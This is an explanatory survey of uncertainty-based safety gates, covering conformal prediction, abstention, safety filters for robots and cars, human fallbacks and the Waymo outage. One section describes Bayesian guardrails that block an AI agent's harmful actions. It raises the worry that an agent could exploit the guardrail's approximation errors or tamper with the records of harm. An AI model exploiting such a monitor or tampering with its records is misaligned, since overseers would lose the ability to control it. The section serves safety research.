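A method can have the correct long-run hit rate and still make useless predictions. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives the example of a program that ignores the data and, 90% of the time, returns a set so wide that it can't miss. The rest of the time it returns a set of zero width. Its hit rate is 90%, but someone who acts on one of the zero-width sets is almost certain to be wrong. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, make the same objection and instead measure how far the hit rate is from its target at each step, given the past. This requires more assumptions about the data. They assume that the cases are independent, though their distribution may drift.

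Keeping the average miss rate very close to its target can even do harm when conditions are stable. Over a million steps, a method that misses each time with probability 10% would typically end up about 300 misses above or below the expected 100,000. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 is never more than 181 away. To stay that close, it has to offset a lucky run by narrowing its sets until it misses more often. This is perverse in a safety system, because the system takes more risk after it has performed well.

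Gui and colleagues work out when a guarantee on the average makes the hit rate less steady. Suppose the average must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of its target on any data. If β is at most ½, a method can meet this requirement and still keep its hit rate as steady as split conformal prediction does on independent data, up to a constant factor. If β is larger, the requirement is tighter than chance variation, and the hit rate must swing more. Their method uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the average is about to leave the permitted range. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later version of the adaptive method that also has bounds for short periods and doesn't require the size of the drift in advance.

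### Adaptive gates and missing feedback

When applied to a gate, Kotte's version of the adaptive method counts an abstention as a step without an error, so it controls the error rate over all inputs rather than over released outputs. A gate that releases a fifth of its outputs and gets half of those wrong has errors on 10% of inputs but a selective risk of 50%.

This version helped with gradual change. When Kotte split the data in their original order to imitate drift over time, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 configurations and the adaptive one in 1. Neither worked well when the dataset changed. In 16 runs with a 10% target, Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 runs, as did the adaptive one at each of seven step sizes. In the few runs that met the target, the threshold withheld nearly everything.

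Much of this failure was unavoidable, since the models' error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, which puts the abstention floor between 33% and 82%. The adaptive gate also received feedback on whether an output was right only if it released that output. It therefore could not detect an improvement in conditions while it withheld outputs, and it could detect a deterioration only by releasing errors. Kotte proves that with this kind of feedback, and when conditions can change arbitrarily, no gate that ever releases an output can guarantee its selective risk at all times.

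A gate that also receives the correct answers for withheld cases can do better. Kotte tested one that releases an output only while the accumulated evidence certifies the target. It met the target in all 16 runs and released 65–97% of outputs on data where the target was achievable. Someone has to supply the correct answers, which is realistic if a doctor already reviews every withheld case but much less so if withheld requests are dropped.

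Labelling a sample of cases takes less work than labelling them all. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has a random sample of recent cases labelled and uses the labels to compute an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system hands cases to its fallback and may return to an earlier model or retrain. The sample must be random, because labelling only suspicious-looking cases would bias the estimate. The bound applies to a window of recent cases, so a sudden change can still cause errors before enough labels arrive.

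### Errors concentrated in one group

The overall error rate can be within budget while the rate for one group is far above it, even when nothing has changed since calibration. Suppose a gate releases 900 labels for common tumours, of which 5% are wrong, and 100 for a rare type, of which half are wrong. The overall error rate is 9.5%, within a budget of 10%.

The gate also becomes unsafe overall if the rare type becomes more common. Salem, Pontes and colleagues tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), using multiple-choice questions grouped by features such as difficulty. When the mix of groups shifted, a single threshold exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials. They then calibrated a threshold for every group and for broader categories, and the gate used the most specific certified threshold that a case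 met. For two of three models on a set of science questions, this removed all violations in 500 trials, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set of questions, the models either abstained entirely or still had some excess errors.

Setting a separate threshold for each group takes far more labelled data. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many released calibration cases each group needs for an 80% chance of a certificate, with a budget of 10% and a 5% chance that any certificate is wrong.

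| Number of groups | True error rate | Released cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of cases needed per group grows slowly with the number of groups, although fifty groups together need 22,500. The number depends much more on the gap between the true error rate and the budget. Reducing that gap from five percentage points to one makes the requirement 30 times as large, because the sample must be large enough to distinguish an error rate of 9% from one of 10%.

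Merging groups reduces the number of certificates, but a merged group can again hide a group with a high error rate. Priye and colleagues wrote a program that chooses which groups to merge so that the certified gates release as many outputs as possible. When given the true error rates, the program achieved coverage 15.7 percentage points higher than merging groups into units of similar size did. With estimated error rates, the gain was 0.5 points. The gain was 6.0 points when the program generated candidate groupings on one part of the data and chose among them on another.

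A gate can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) studied five datasets on which models tend to rely on misleading cues. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Patients with this condition often already have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It can then miss the fluid, with high confidence, in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be untreated. A stricter gate removes the least confident answers first, so it keeps errors like these.

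In one dataset, the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Withholding half the outputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On celebrity photographs labelled by hair color, the worst group's accuracy fell as the gate became stricter. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, it both rose and fell.

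Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative when its answer is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve centred below zero, the model is wrong on more than half of that group, and its most confident answers are wrong even more often, so a stricter gate lowers the group's accuracy. When they trained models to reach similar accuracy in all groups before adding a gate, stricter gates improved accuracy in every group. This training requires group labels, which a developer may not have.

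Abstention rates can also differ between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be higher in groups with little training data, so members of those groups lose the model's help more often. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) compared abstention rates for programs that predict how students will answer questions, using one threshold that withheld 20% of predictions overall. The share withheld varied only from 19% to 22% between genders, but it rose from 15–18% for the youngest year groups to 22–29% for the oldest. A school could equalize these shares by setting a separate threshold for each year, but if older students' answers are harder to predict, the predictions released for them would then contain more errors.

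## Using uncertainty to tighten or replace a constraint

A gate with a single threshold either releases an output or withholds it. A system can instead use the uncertainty to change the constraint that projection enforces, so that the permitted actions become more cautious as the uncertainty grows.

### A margin that grows with uncertainty

Suppose a vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² and its sensors report an obstacle 40 m ahead. Stopping from speed v takes v²/10 metres, so the vehicle may drive at up to 20 m/s. If the reading may be wrong by up to e metres, the obstacle could be only 40 − e metres away, and the limit becomes

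v ≤ √(10(40 − e)).

The limit is 15.8 m/s with an error of up to 15 m, but zero with an error of up to 40 m, so the vehicle may only stop. Abstention can be seen as the extreme case of a tightened constraint, because when stopping is the only action left in the feasible set, projection has the same effect as a gate that withholds every command and stops the vehicle.

A gate alone handles intermediate values of e badly. Suppose it stops the vehicle when e exceeds 15 m and otherwise leaves the limit at 20 m/s. At e = 14 m, it permits 20 m/s, although the obstacle may be 26 m away and the vehicle needs 40 m to stop from that speed. At e = 16 m, it stops the vehicle, although 15.5 m/s would be safe.

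The margin is only as reliable as e. If e comes from a conformal method with a 99% hit rate and the sensor takes ten readings a second, the true distance falls outside the stated range about once every ten seconds on average. Most of these misses may be harmless because the next reading corrects them in time, but the hit rate doesn't measure how many are.

The margin can also depend on confidence in the controller. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), a monitor scores this confidence between 0 and 1, and the score selects one of several safety filters. The filters are ordered so that a more conservative one never leaves a smaller margin to the unsafe states. If the least conservative filter is safe on its own, a misleading score can make the system slow but not unsafe.

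A sudden rise in uncertainty is harder to handle. Suppose the vehicle is driving at 20 m/s, 40 m from the reported obstacle, when fog raises e from 0 to 15 m. The speed limit immediately drops to 15.8 m/s, but the vehicle can't slow down that quickly. If the obstacle is really 25 m away, the vehicle hits it at 12.2 m/s even with full braking, although it had obeyed every constraint until then. To avoid the collision, it would have had to slow down before the fog, which requires predicting where the uncertainty will be high.

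### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) make this kind of prediction for robots that work from camera images. Their method, UNISafe, uses a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action would change that state. A safety filter can run a reachability analysis on these predictions instead of on equations of motion.

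The training recordings never show every possible accident. In one simulation, they contained no example of a car entering a certain dangerous region, and the world model predicted that a car driving into it would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive in.

UNISafe therefore counts high uncertainty as a failure in its own right:

1. Several extra networks (five for the robot arms, ten for the car) each predict the next latent state as a bell curve. Their disagreement u has the same form as the epistemic part of a classifier's uncertainty, but uses a type of entropy that is easier to compute for bell curves.
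2. A conformal method sets a threshold ε, above which a prediction counts as out-of-distribution.
3. The safety margin of a state becomes ℓ(z, u) = min{ℓ_z(z), κ(ε − u)}. Here ℓ_z(z) is negative in known failures, such as a toppled block, and κ is a positive constant. The margin is therefore negative if the latent state z is a known failure or the uncertainty is above the threshold.
4. The reachability analysis computes V, the smallest margin the robot will meet from a given state if it always takes the safest action. It solves V = min{ℓ, max V(next state)}, where the maximum runs over the possible actions.
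5. At run time, the filter predicts where the proposed action would lead. If V there is above a small positive number, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it takes the backup action with the highest V.

Because u is part of the state, V is negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid high uncertainty, even if the uncertainty is not yet high. In the fog example, such a filter would slow the vehicle in advance if its networks start to disagree when they predict the drive into the fog.

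To set ε, the program takes calibration recordings, which it did not use for training, and finds for each one the uncertainty that only a small share of its steps, say 5%, exceed. Split conformal prediction then picks ε from these values so that a new recording from the same source has, for instance, a 90% chance of exceeding ε in at most 5% of its steps. This is the only guarantee that Seo and colleagues prove, and it limits false alarms in familiar situations. It does not cover how many unfamiliar situations the threshold catches, because the calibration recordings contain none.

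How well the filter catches unsafe states therefore has to be tested by experiment. In a simulation where the recordings showed only safe driving, it recognized 95% of them. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows results from 1,000 random starting positions.

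| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Reachability, ignoring uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter in the last row uses total uncertainty, which includes noise as well as lack of knowledge. It had the fewest failures, but a difference of two points could be chance, and it left far more runs unfinished. Noise is present even in familiar situations, so a filter that tries to avoid it intervenes when there is little to gain. Total uncertainty is better for deciding whether to release a diagnosis, but the aim here is to find predictions that the world model has no basis for, and noise hides them.

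Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, with a world model trained on 720 recordings. They replayed 50 command sequences that had made the tower collapse, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter that ignores uncertainty.

A 20% failure rate in simulation is still far too high for most dangerous work, and no theorem bounds it. Seo and colleagues say their guarantee covers only one component of the system. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that the guarantees of conformal monitors in general apply to the monitor's score and do not by themselves prove that the system is safe when conditions change. UNISafe also assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and meets no unknown disturbance. If the backup action is itself uncertain, the filter has no reliable action to substitute, and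 the remaining option is to halt.

### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Disagreement reveals an error only if the networks make different mistakes. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles near a slippery patch. The car moved 1.5 times as fast on the patch as in the 1,500 recordings used to train its world model. The disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car crashed. It was no higher inside the patch than outside, presumably because all the networks had learned from the same ordinary driving.

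Another filter, ACoFi, is more or less conservative depending on whether its estimates of V are consistent from one step to the next. The car also crashed with this filter. All the estimates came from the same wrong world model, so they could be consistent and still be wrong about the car.

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what happens next. After every step it computes the prediction error ‖z − ẑ‖, the distance between the predicted latent state ẑ and the state z inferred from the new camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius q, which grows when errors are larger than expected. The filter then assumes that the next state could lie anywhere within q of the prediction, and uses the worst value in that ball:

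V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

If V̄ is too low, the backup policy takes over. For the braking vehicle, the state would include the distance to the obstacle. If the predicted distance is 40 m and the ball has a radius of 15 m, its worst point is at 25 m, which gives the same speed limit as before, but the radius now comes from the model's recent errors.

A latent state can contain over a thousand numbers, so the program has to search for the worst point in the ball by gradient descent. Some points in the ball correspond to no physical situation. A cap on q, set from calibration recordings, keeps the search close to the prediction. The filter starts with q at the cap because it has no errors to learn from yet. In the test, the prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery patch, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle.

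Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for their simulated robot arm, there is at least a 95% chance that this happens on no more than

30% + 17/T

of the steps, where T is the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, the bound is 47%. It also requires the run to be exchangeable with the calibration recordings, which may fail if those contain no recovery maneuvers. And even a ball that contains the true state does not ensure safety, because V comes from the same world model and may rate a dangerous state as safe. The theorem therefore gives no limit on accidents, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

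In the arm simulation, the robot had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model made only its ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods'. Cao and Bansal then made the predictions worse by changing the length of the model's time step or delaying the camera images. Under these conditions, the new filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures.

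UNISafe achieved this partly by stalling. Its uncertainty score kept crossing the threshold, and the backup policy often failed to bring the arm back to a familiar state, so many runs ended unfinished. This kind of score was too low on the slippery patch but too high here. Cao and Bansal defend their own filter's unfinished runs by pointing out that a failure is irreversible, while an unfinished run leaves everything intact, and that argument also supports UNISafe. Which filter is better depends on how bad a broken vase is compared with a stalled robot.

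The task on a real arm was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still prevented many, but the other two prevented few. When the camera images were ten steps old (two thirds of a second), the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The replays could not show whether UNISafe would stall, because the recorded commands continued whatever the arm did.

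Because it searches for the worst state, the new filter needed 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. That was still fast enough for the arm, which required a command only every 67 milliseconds. A more basic limitation is that the filter reacts to errors only after they occur. The car had room to turn away after its first wrong predictions, but a slippery patch right next to an obstacle might leave it no room. UNISafe can act before an error occurs, but only if its networks disagree.

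### What a large correction reveals

Projection also compares the model with something outside it, namely the constraints. If the correct answer is feasible, the raw output's error is at least the distance that projection moves it. Alam, Uddin and Pasha (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, add this distance to the model's own estimate of its variance:

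new σ² = σ² + λ‖P(y) − y‖².

Suppose the dispatch network returns (75, 45) with a standard deviation of 3 megawatts. Projection moves this plan to (60, 40), a squared distance of 250. With λ = 0.5, the value Alam and colleagues use, the standard deviation rises to 11.6 megawatts.

In a test on predictions of the formation energy of inorganic materials, removing the term raised the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) from 0.044 to 0.052 but did not change the accuracy of the predictions. The benefit is modest, since the full method's calibration error varied by about 0.006 between training runs.

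A large correction shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, which may be a faulty meter or a controller that trained behind a safety filter and never learned to avoid unsafe proposals. A small correction doesn't prove that the plan is accurate, since a wrong plan can meet every constraint.

In *NeuroForge*, Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) tested networks that predict airflow around a wing, measuring how well the size of a prediction's violation of the equations of fluid motion ranks its error. Like the distance to the nearest feasible flow, the size of the violation can be computed without the correct answer. It identified the worst tenth of predictions with an AUROC of about 0.9. Withholding the 10% of cases with the largest violations achieved 67% of the error reduction possible with a perfect ranking. Combining violation size with ensemble disagreement raised that to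 91%.

However, reducing the violation did not reduce the error. As Jabbary and Ghanavati ran more steps of a learned correction, one measure of the error fell from 3.92 to 2.29 while the violation rose from 0.11 to 0.62. The error inequality for projection doesn't apply here because it requires the correct answer to be feasible. The program checks the equations on a grid too coarse to capture the flow fully, so even the reference solution violates them. Some errors also leave the violation unchanged, so the violation can't be used to detect them.

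*Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the constraint violation as the score in a conformal method, so calibration needs no correct answers. The guarantee therefore covers the size of the violation, not the error of the prediction.

A gate that receives only corrected outputs can't measure how far the correction moved them, and it may also miss disagreement within the ensemble. For example, projection sends both (75, 45) and (5000, −3000) to (60, 40), so two networks that returned these plans would appear to agree perfectly. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) shows the same effect in a network that predicts a distribution. Conditioning on a linear equality reduces the predicted variance of each output, and the reduction is largest when the constraint is hard.

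Some of this reduction is justified. If two networks return (58, 38) and (62, 42), they disagree only about the total, which the demand figure determines. The gate should therefore receive both the raw and the corrected outputs, so that calibration can determine which disagreements predict errors. Its threshold should still depend on the errors of the corrected outputs, since it releases those. Jabbary and Ghanavati calibrate their error ranges using the errors of corrected outputs because correction changes the distribution of errors.

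### Blocking an action because of one plausible hypothesis

An average over several models can hide a warning from one of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose blocking an AI agent's action if any plausible hypothesis about the world gives it too high a probability of harm. A program starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each, which it updates by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Suppose the list has four entries:

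| Hypothesis | Current probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 50% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the current probabilities, is 7%. If the limit is 10%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action, which would be a serious mistake if C is correct.

The program ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and treats a hypothesis as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps A, B and C. The highest probability of harm among them is 50%, so it blocks the action. With α = 0.1, it keeps only A and B. The highest probability of harm is then 2%, and the guardrail is less cautious than if it used the average.

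The guarantee holds if α < δP, where P is the prior probability of the correct hypothesis. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm among the plausible hypotheses is always at least the true probability of harm, for every action. The data need not be independent or come from a stable source.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the correct hypothesis's probability. If the data come from this hypothesis, that reciprocal does not increase on average from one observation to the next. A positive quantity with this property has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the correct hypothesis's probability never falls below δP, which is greater than α. Because the sum in the ranking rule is at most 1, the correct hypothesis then always stays on the plausible list.

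Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds. A payout above a certain limit made the machine explode, so the agent's search for high rewards conflicted with safety. The 1,024 possible payout rules were all equally likely at the start, so a guarantee with δ = 0.1 requires α to be below about 0.0001.

When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions and rewards were both rare. Explosions became frequent when α was close to 1, because the guardrail blocked little. At intermediate values, the results resembled those of a guardrail that uses the average. In this experiment, the proof applied only to settings that made the agent nearly useless. Longer lists of hypotheses make this problem worse, because the prior probability of each hypothesis usually gets smaller.

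The guarantee also assumes that the correct hypothesis is on the list and that the program computes the probabilities exactly. For a realistic model of the world, a neural network would have to approximate them, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit the network's errors. Defining harm is a further problem, because "harm occurs" and "the system records harm" fit the data equally well until the recording first fails. With a small enough α, both hypotheses stay on the list up to that point, so the guardrail could still block a first attempt to tamper with the records if the definition of harm includes tampering.

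Later work replaced the list of hypotheses with a single trained predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a model that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Used as a guardrail, it would reject another system's action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this design and apply the guardrail to the predictor's own answers. The system withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is slightly larger than a rise from 10% to 50%. The rule can therefore block an answer that raises the probability of a rare disaster by a small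 absolute amount, but it could allow a large increase in a risk that is already high.

Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even with the guardrail in place. They group the possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a group. The probability is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, it would be at most one in a million.

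This inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The 2026 paper gives two reasons to expect that they are: the harms it considers would require many coordinated errors, and the proposed training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. But the paper doesn't measure C or R, and it describes requirements for such a system rather than a working system.

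The theorem also defines harm by what the available data imply, so it does not cover dangers the data do not show. Honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and adversarial queries are outside its scope. Finally, the guardrail assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That is reasonable if nothing happens when the system gives no answer, but not if a car is moving at 20 m/s and needs its next command.

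## What happens when the model abstains

When a model abstains, the patient still needs a diagnosis and the moving car still needs its next command. A fallback has to supply it, and the fallback makes mistakes too. Selective risk doesn't include the fallback's mistakes.

### Counting the fallback's errors

Let q be the coverage, r the selective risk and f the fallback's error rate on the withheld cases. The error rate of the whole system is

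total error = q·r + (1 − q)·f.

Without a gate, the model would answer the withheld cases with error rate m, and the total error would be q·r + (1 − q)·m. A gate therefore lowers the total error only if f, the fallback's error rate on the withheld cases, is less than m. These cases are usually the hard ones, so you can't tell from the fallback's accuracy on all cases whether the gate helps.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. A gate releases 800 of the labels, 40 of them wrong, and sends the other 200 scans to a doctor. The model mislabelled 60 of those 200, so m is 30%. The table compares two doctors.

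| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the 800 easier scans | 5% | 2% |
| Error rate on the 200 withheld scans | 20% | 40% |
| Error rate if the doctor reads all 1,000 | 8% | 9.6% |
| Total error with the gate | 8% | 12% |

Both doctors are more accurate than the model overall. With doctor A, the gate lowers the total error from 10% to 8%, which matches A's error on the full set of scans, though A reads only a fifth of them. With doctor B, the gate raises the total error to 12%, which is worse than either B or the model alone. The selective risk is 5% in both cases, so reporting only that figure would make the two systems look equally good.

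The fallback's error rate, f, should also include harm caused by delay, such as a patient getting worse while waiting for a second reading. f can also depend on the threshold, because a stricter gate sends the doctor more scans, and f rises if the doctor has to hurry. Tightening a gate can therefore reduce selective risk while increasing total error.

### Switching to a simpler controller

When a model that controls a machine abstains, another controller often takes over. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a high-performance controller that is too complex to verify with a simple one that engineers have proved safe when started from a known set of states. A switch hands control to the simple one before the machine leaves that set. Aviation engineers call a similar arrangement run-time assurance.

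The switch has to act early enough for the simple controller to succeed. Suppose a car is heading towards a wall at 10 m/s, the simple controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the switch checks the car's state every half second. The car needs 10 m to stop, but the switch must act before the wall is that close, because the learned controller drives the car until the next check. If the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it may cover 5.25 m in that half second and reach 11 m/s, from which it needs 12.1 m to stop. The switch must therefore act whenever the wall is less than 17.35 m away, and earlier still if the brakes respond with a delay.

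An uncertainty gate alone may switch too late, as in the fog example. The system should therefore switch based on distance and speed whatever the uncertainty score is, and a high score should only make it switch sooner.

Returning control to the learned controller needs a stricter test than taking it away. After half a second of braking from 17.35 m, the car is 13 m from the wall and moving at 7.5 m/s. At that speed, the same calculation gives a switching threshold of 11.2 m, so the switch could hand back control at once. The learned controller might then accelerate, and the car would lurch as control passed back and forth. Designers avoid this by requiring extra distance before the handover or by keeping the simple controller in charge for a minimum time. If uncertainty triggered the switch, the uncertainty score should also stay low for a while before the handover. The learned controller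 should start from the car's current speed and steering angle, since a command based on old values could cause a jolt.

As with a safety filter, a faulty distance sensor can void the guarantee, because the switch and the simple controller may both rely on that sensor.

### Gated models in computer systems

A fallback can be useful without a safety proof if it fails under different conditions from the model. Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure*, tested gates in three computer systems. The time available for a decision, which ranged from minutes to a few microseconds, largely determined which uncertainty score and fallback were practical.

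The slowest task was designing servers for Google. Engineers want to predict how heavily a planned server will use its memory connection so they can build in enough capacity. Six ordinary models had average errors of 7% to 9% on the server types in their training data, but 56% to 94% on a new type called Amber. Gohil and colleagues then trained a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a fixed number. They ran it repeatedly, drawing new parameter values each time, and used the standard deviation of the predictions as the uncertainty score.

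The Bayesian network was slightly less accurate than the other models on familiar servers, with an error of 8.7%, and it also failed on Amber, with an error of 48%. But its uncertainty rose from 1.2 to 15.6 gigabytes per second, so a gate could have caught the failure. Unfamiliar servers didn't always raise the uncertainty this much. When the training data covered only two server types, the network had errors of about 12% on two unfamiliar but similar ones, and its uncertainty stayed below 4 gigabytes per second. When a gate withholds a prediction, the engineer can run a detailed simulation, which takes hours, or drop the design.

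The second system, Sinan, decides every second how much processor time each part of a web application gets. Its training data covered loads of up to about 150 users. As the load grew to 450, the share of requests that missed the response-time target rose from almost nothing to over 22%. Doing nothing would be unsafe because queues would keep growing, so the gate switched to a simple rule that adds processors when the existing ones are busy. The rule runs alongside the model, so its answer is ready as soon as the gate needs it.

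A gate based on conformal prediction reduced violations by 2–11% with similar processor use. A Bayesian network reduced them by 4–16%, but it would have had to replace Sinan's model, which the researchers had assumed was fixed. A more cautious rule used on its own led to the fewest violations but used up to three times as much processor time.

The third system, Heimdall, predicts whether a storage drive will be slow to answer a request and, if so, sends the request to another drive. A typical request takes about 100 microseconds. The Bayesian network needed 238 microseconds to produce a score. Conformal prediction needed about 500 with a thousand calibration cases, and with a hundred it was faster but flagged 99.84% of requests. Measuring the distance from the average training example took 7 microseconds, so it was the only practical choice, although it has the weakest theoretical basis of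 the three.

The fallback sends uncertain requests to both drives and uses the first response. With Euclidean distance, the gate flagged about 5% of requests as uncertain, and 99.9th-percentile latency fell by 56%. With a distance that accounts for correlations between the inputs, latency fell by 57%, but the gate flagged 17% of requests. Euclidean distance is the better choice because each flagged request goes to two drives.

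No uncertainty score was best in all three systems. The same study found that thresholds are easier to set for some scores than for others. A Bayesian or conformal score is in the units of the prediction, so a server designer can decide how many gigabytes per second of error to tolerate. A distance between lists of numbers isn't in those units, so the researchers had to set its threshold from the training data.

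### Stopping or asking a person

Stopping is the simplest fallback, but it works only where standing still does no harm. A factory robot can usually stop safely, but an airplane can't stop in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a collision. Pulling over is safer, but the car has to steer through traffic to do it, and may have to rely on the same cameras and software that produced the output the gate withheld.

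A person can handle cases that no simple rule covers, given enough time. But a car moving at 20 m/s travels 200 m in the ten seconds a remote assistant might take to respond, so the assistant can't supply its next steering command. The car needs an automatic fallback for those seconds, and the assistant can then decide what the car should do next.

The person also needs information that the model lacked. A doctor who looks at the same blurred scan may be no more certain than the model, but a new scan could settle the question. The abstention floor gives the minimum average share of cases sent to people, but there have to be enough people to handle the busiest hour.

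### Referring scans to doctors

A hospital can try to refer only the cases on which its doctors do better than its model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns which cases to refer from past cases with known outcomes. It compares how the model and the clinicians performed at each level of the model's score, then relies on whichever did better. On past breast-screening data from the UK, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false alarms than the standard reading by two specialists, with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. These results were calculated from old records, so they don't show how doctors perform when they know that a model has passed them the difficult scans.

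The Swedish MASAI trial tested a related division of labor in actual screening of over 100,000 women. Software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest, while in the control group two radiologists read every mammogram. Results from 2025 showed 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers detected than in the control group. In the final results, published in 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 had a cancer found between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates count missed cancers whether the software or a radiologist was at fault, as a measure of total error should. But the trial is only indirect evidence about gates, because the software sorted mammograms by risk, not uncertainty, and a radiologist still read every one.

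Research on gates usually measures only the released outputs. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict when an ensemble will mislabel a medical image. The network uses the top probability in the ensemble's average prediction and the entropy of that prediction. A hospital sets targets for accuracy and referral rate, and a program searches for the threshold that best balances them along with calibration. The experiments used targets of 99% accuracy and 5% referrals.

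On chest X-rays, with an ensemble of five networks, the gate withheld 4.3% of images, and 99.75% of the released labels were right. A plain threshold on the top probability withheld 9.5% for almost the same accuracy. On one set of brain scans, the gate missed both targets: it withheld 7.4% and got 95.4% of the rest right. Another method reached 97.6% on those scans but withheld 61.4% of them. A department with 1,000 such scans a week would have to read 74 of them with the gate and 614 with the other method.

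The total error on the brain scans depends on what share of the withheld scans the doctors misread. It would be 5% if they misread a tenth and 8% if they misread half. Nguyen Hong and colleagues report an average improvement of 68% in the area under the risk–coverage curve across twelve datasets. But when an image can have only two labels, the top probability determines the entropy, so the entropy adds no information. A large gain on such a task must have some other cause, which is a reason to test the gate again before relying on it.

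### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis there stopped in the street. In a filing to its state regulator, Waymo (2026) said that the cars' confirmation requests contributed to the problem. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer.

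Traffic lights began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these were at dark lights, and some were due to ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo had earlier said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So the cars handled most intersections, but the much smaller number of delayed answers still caused serious problems.

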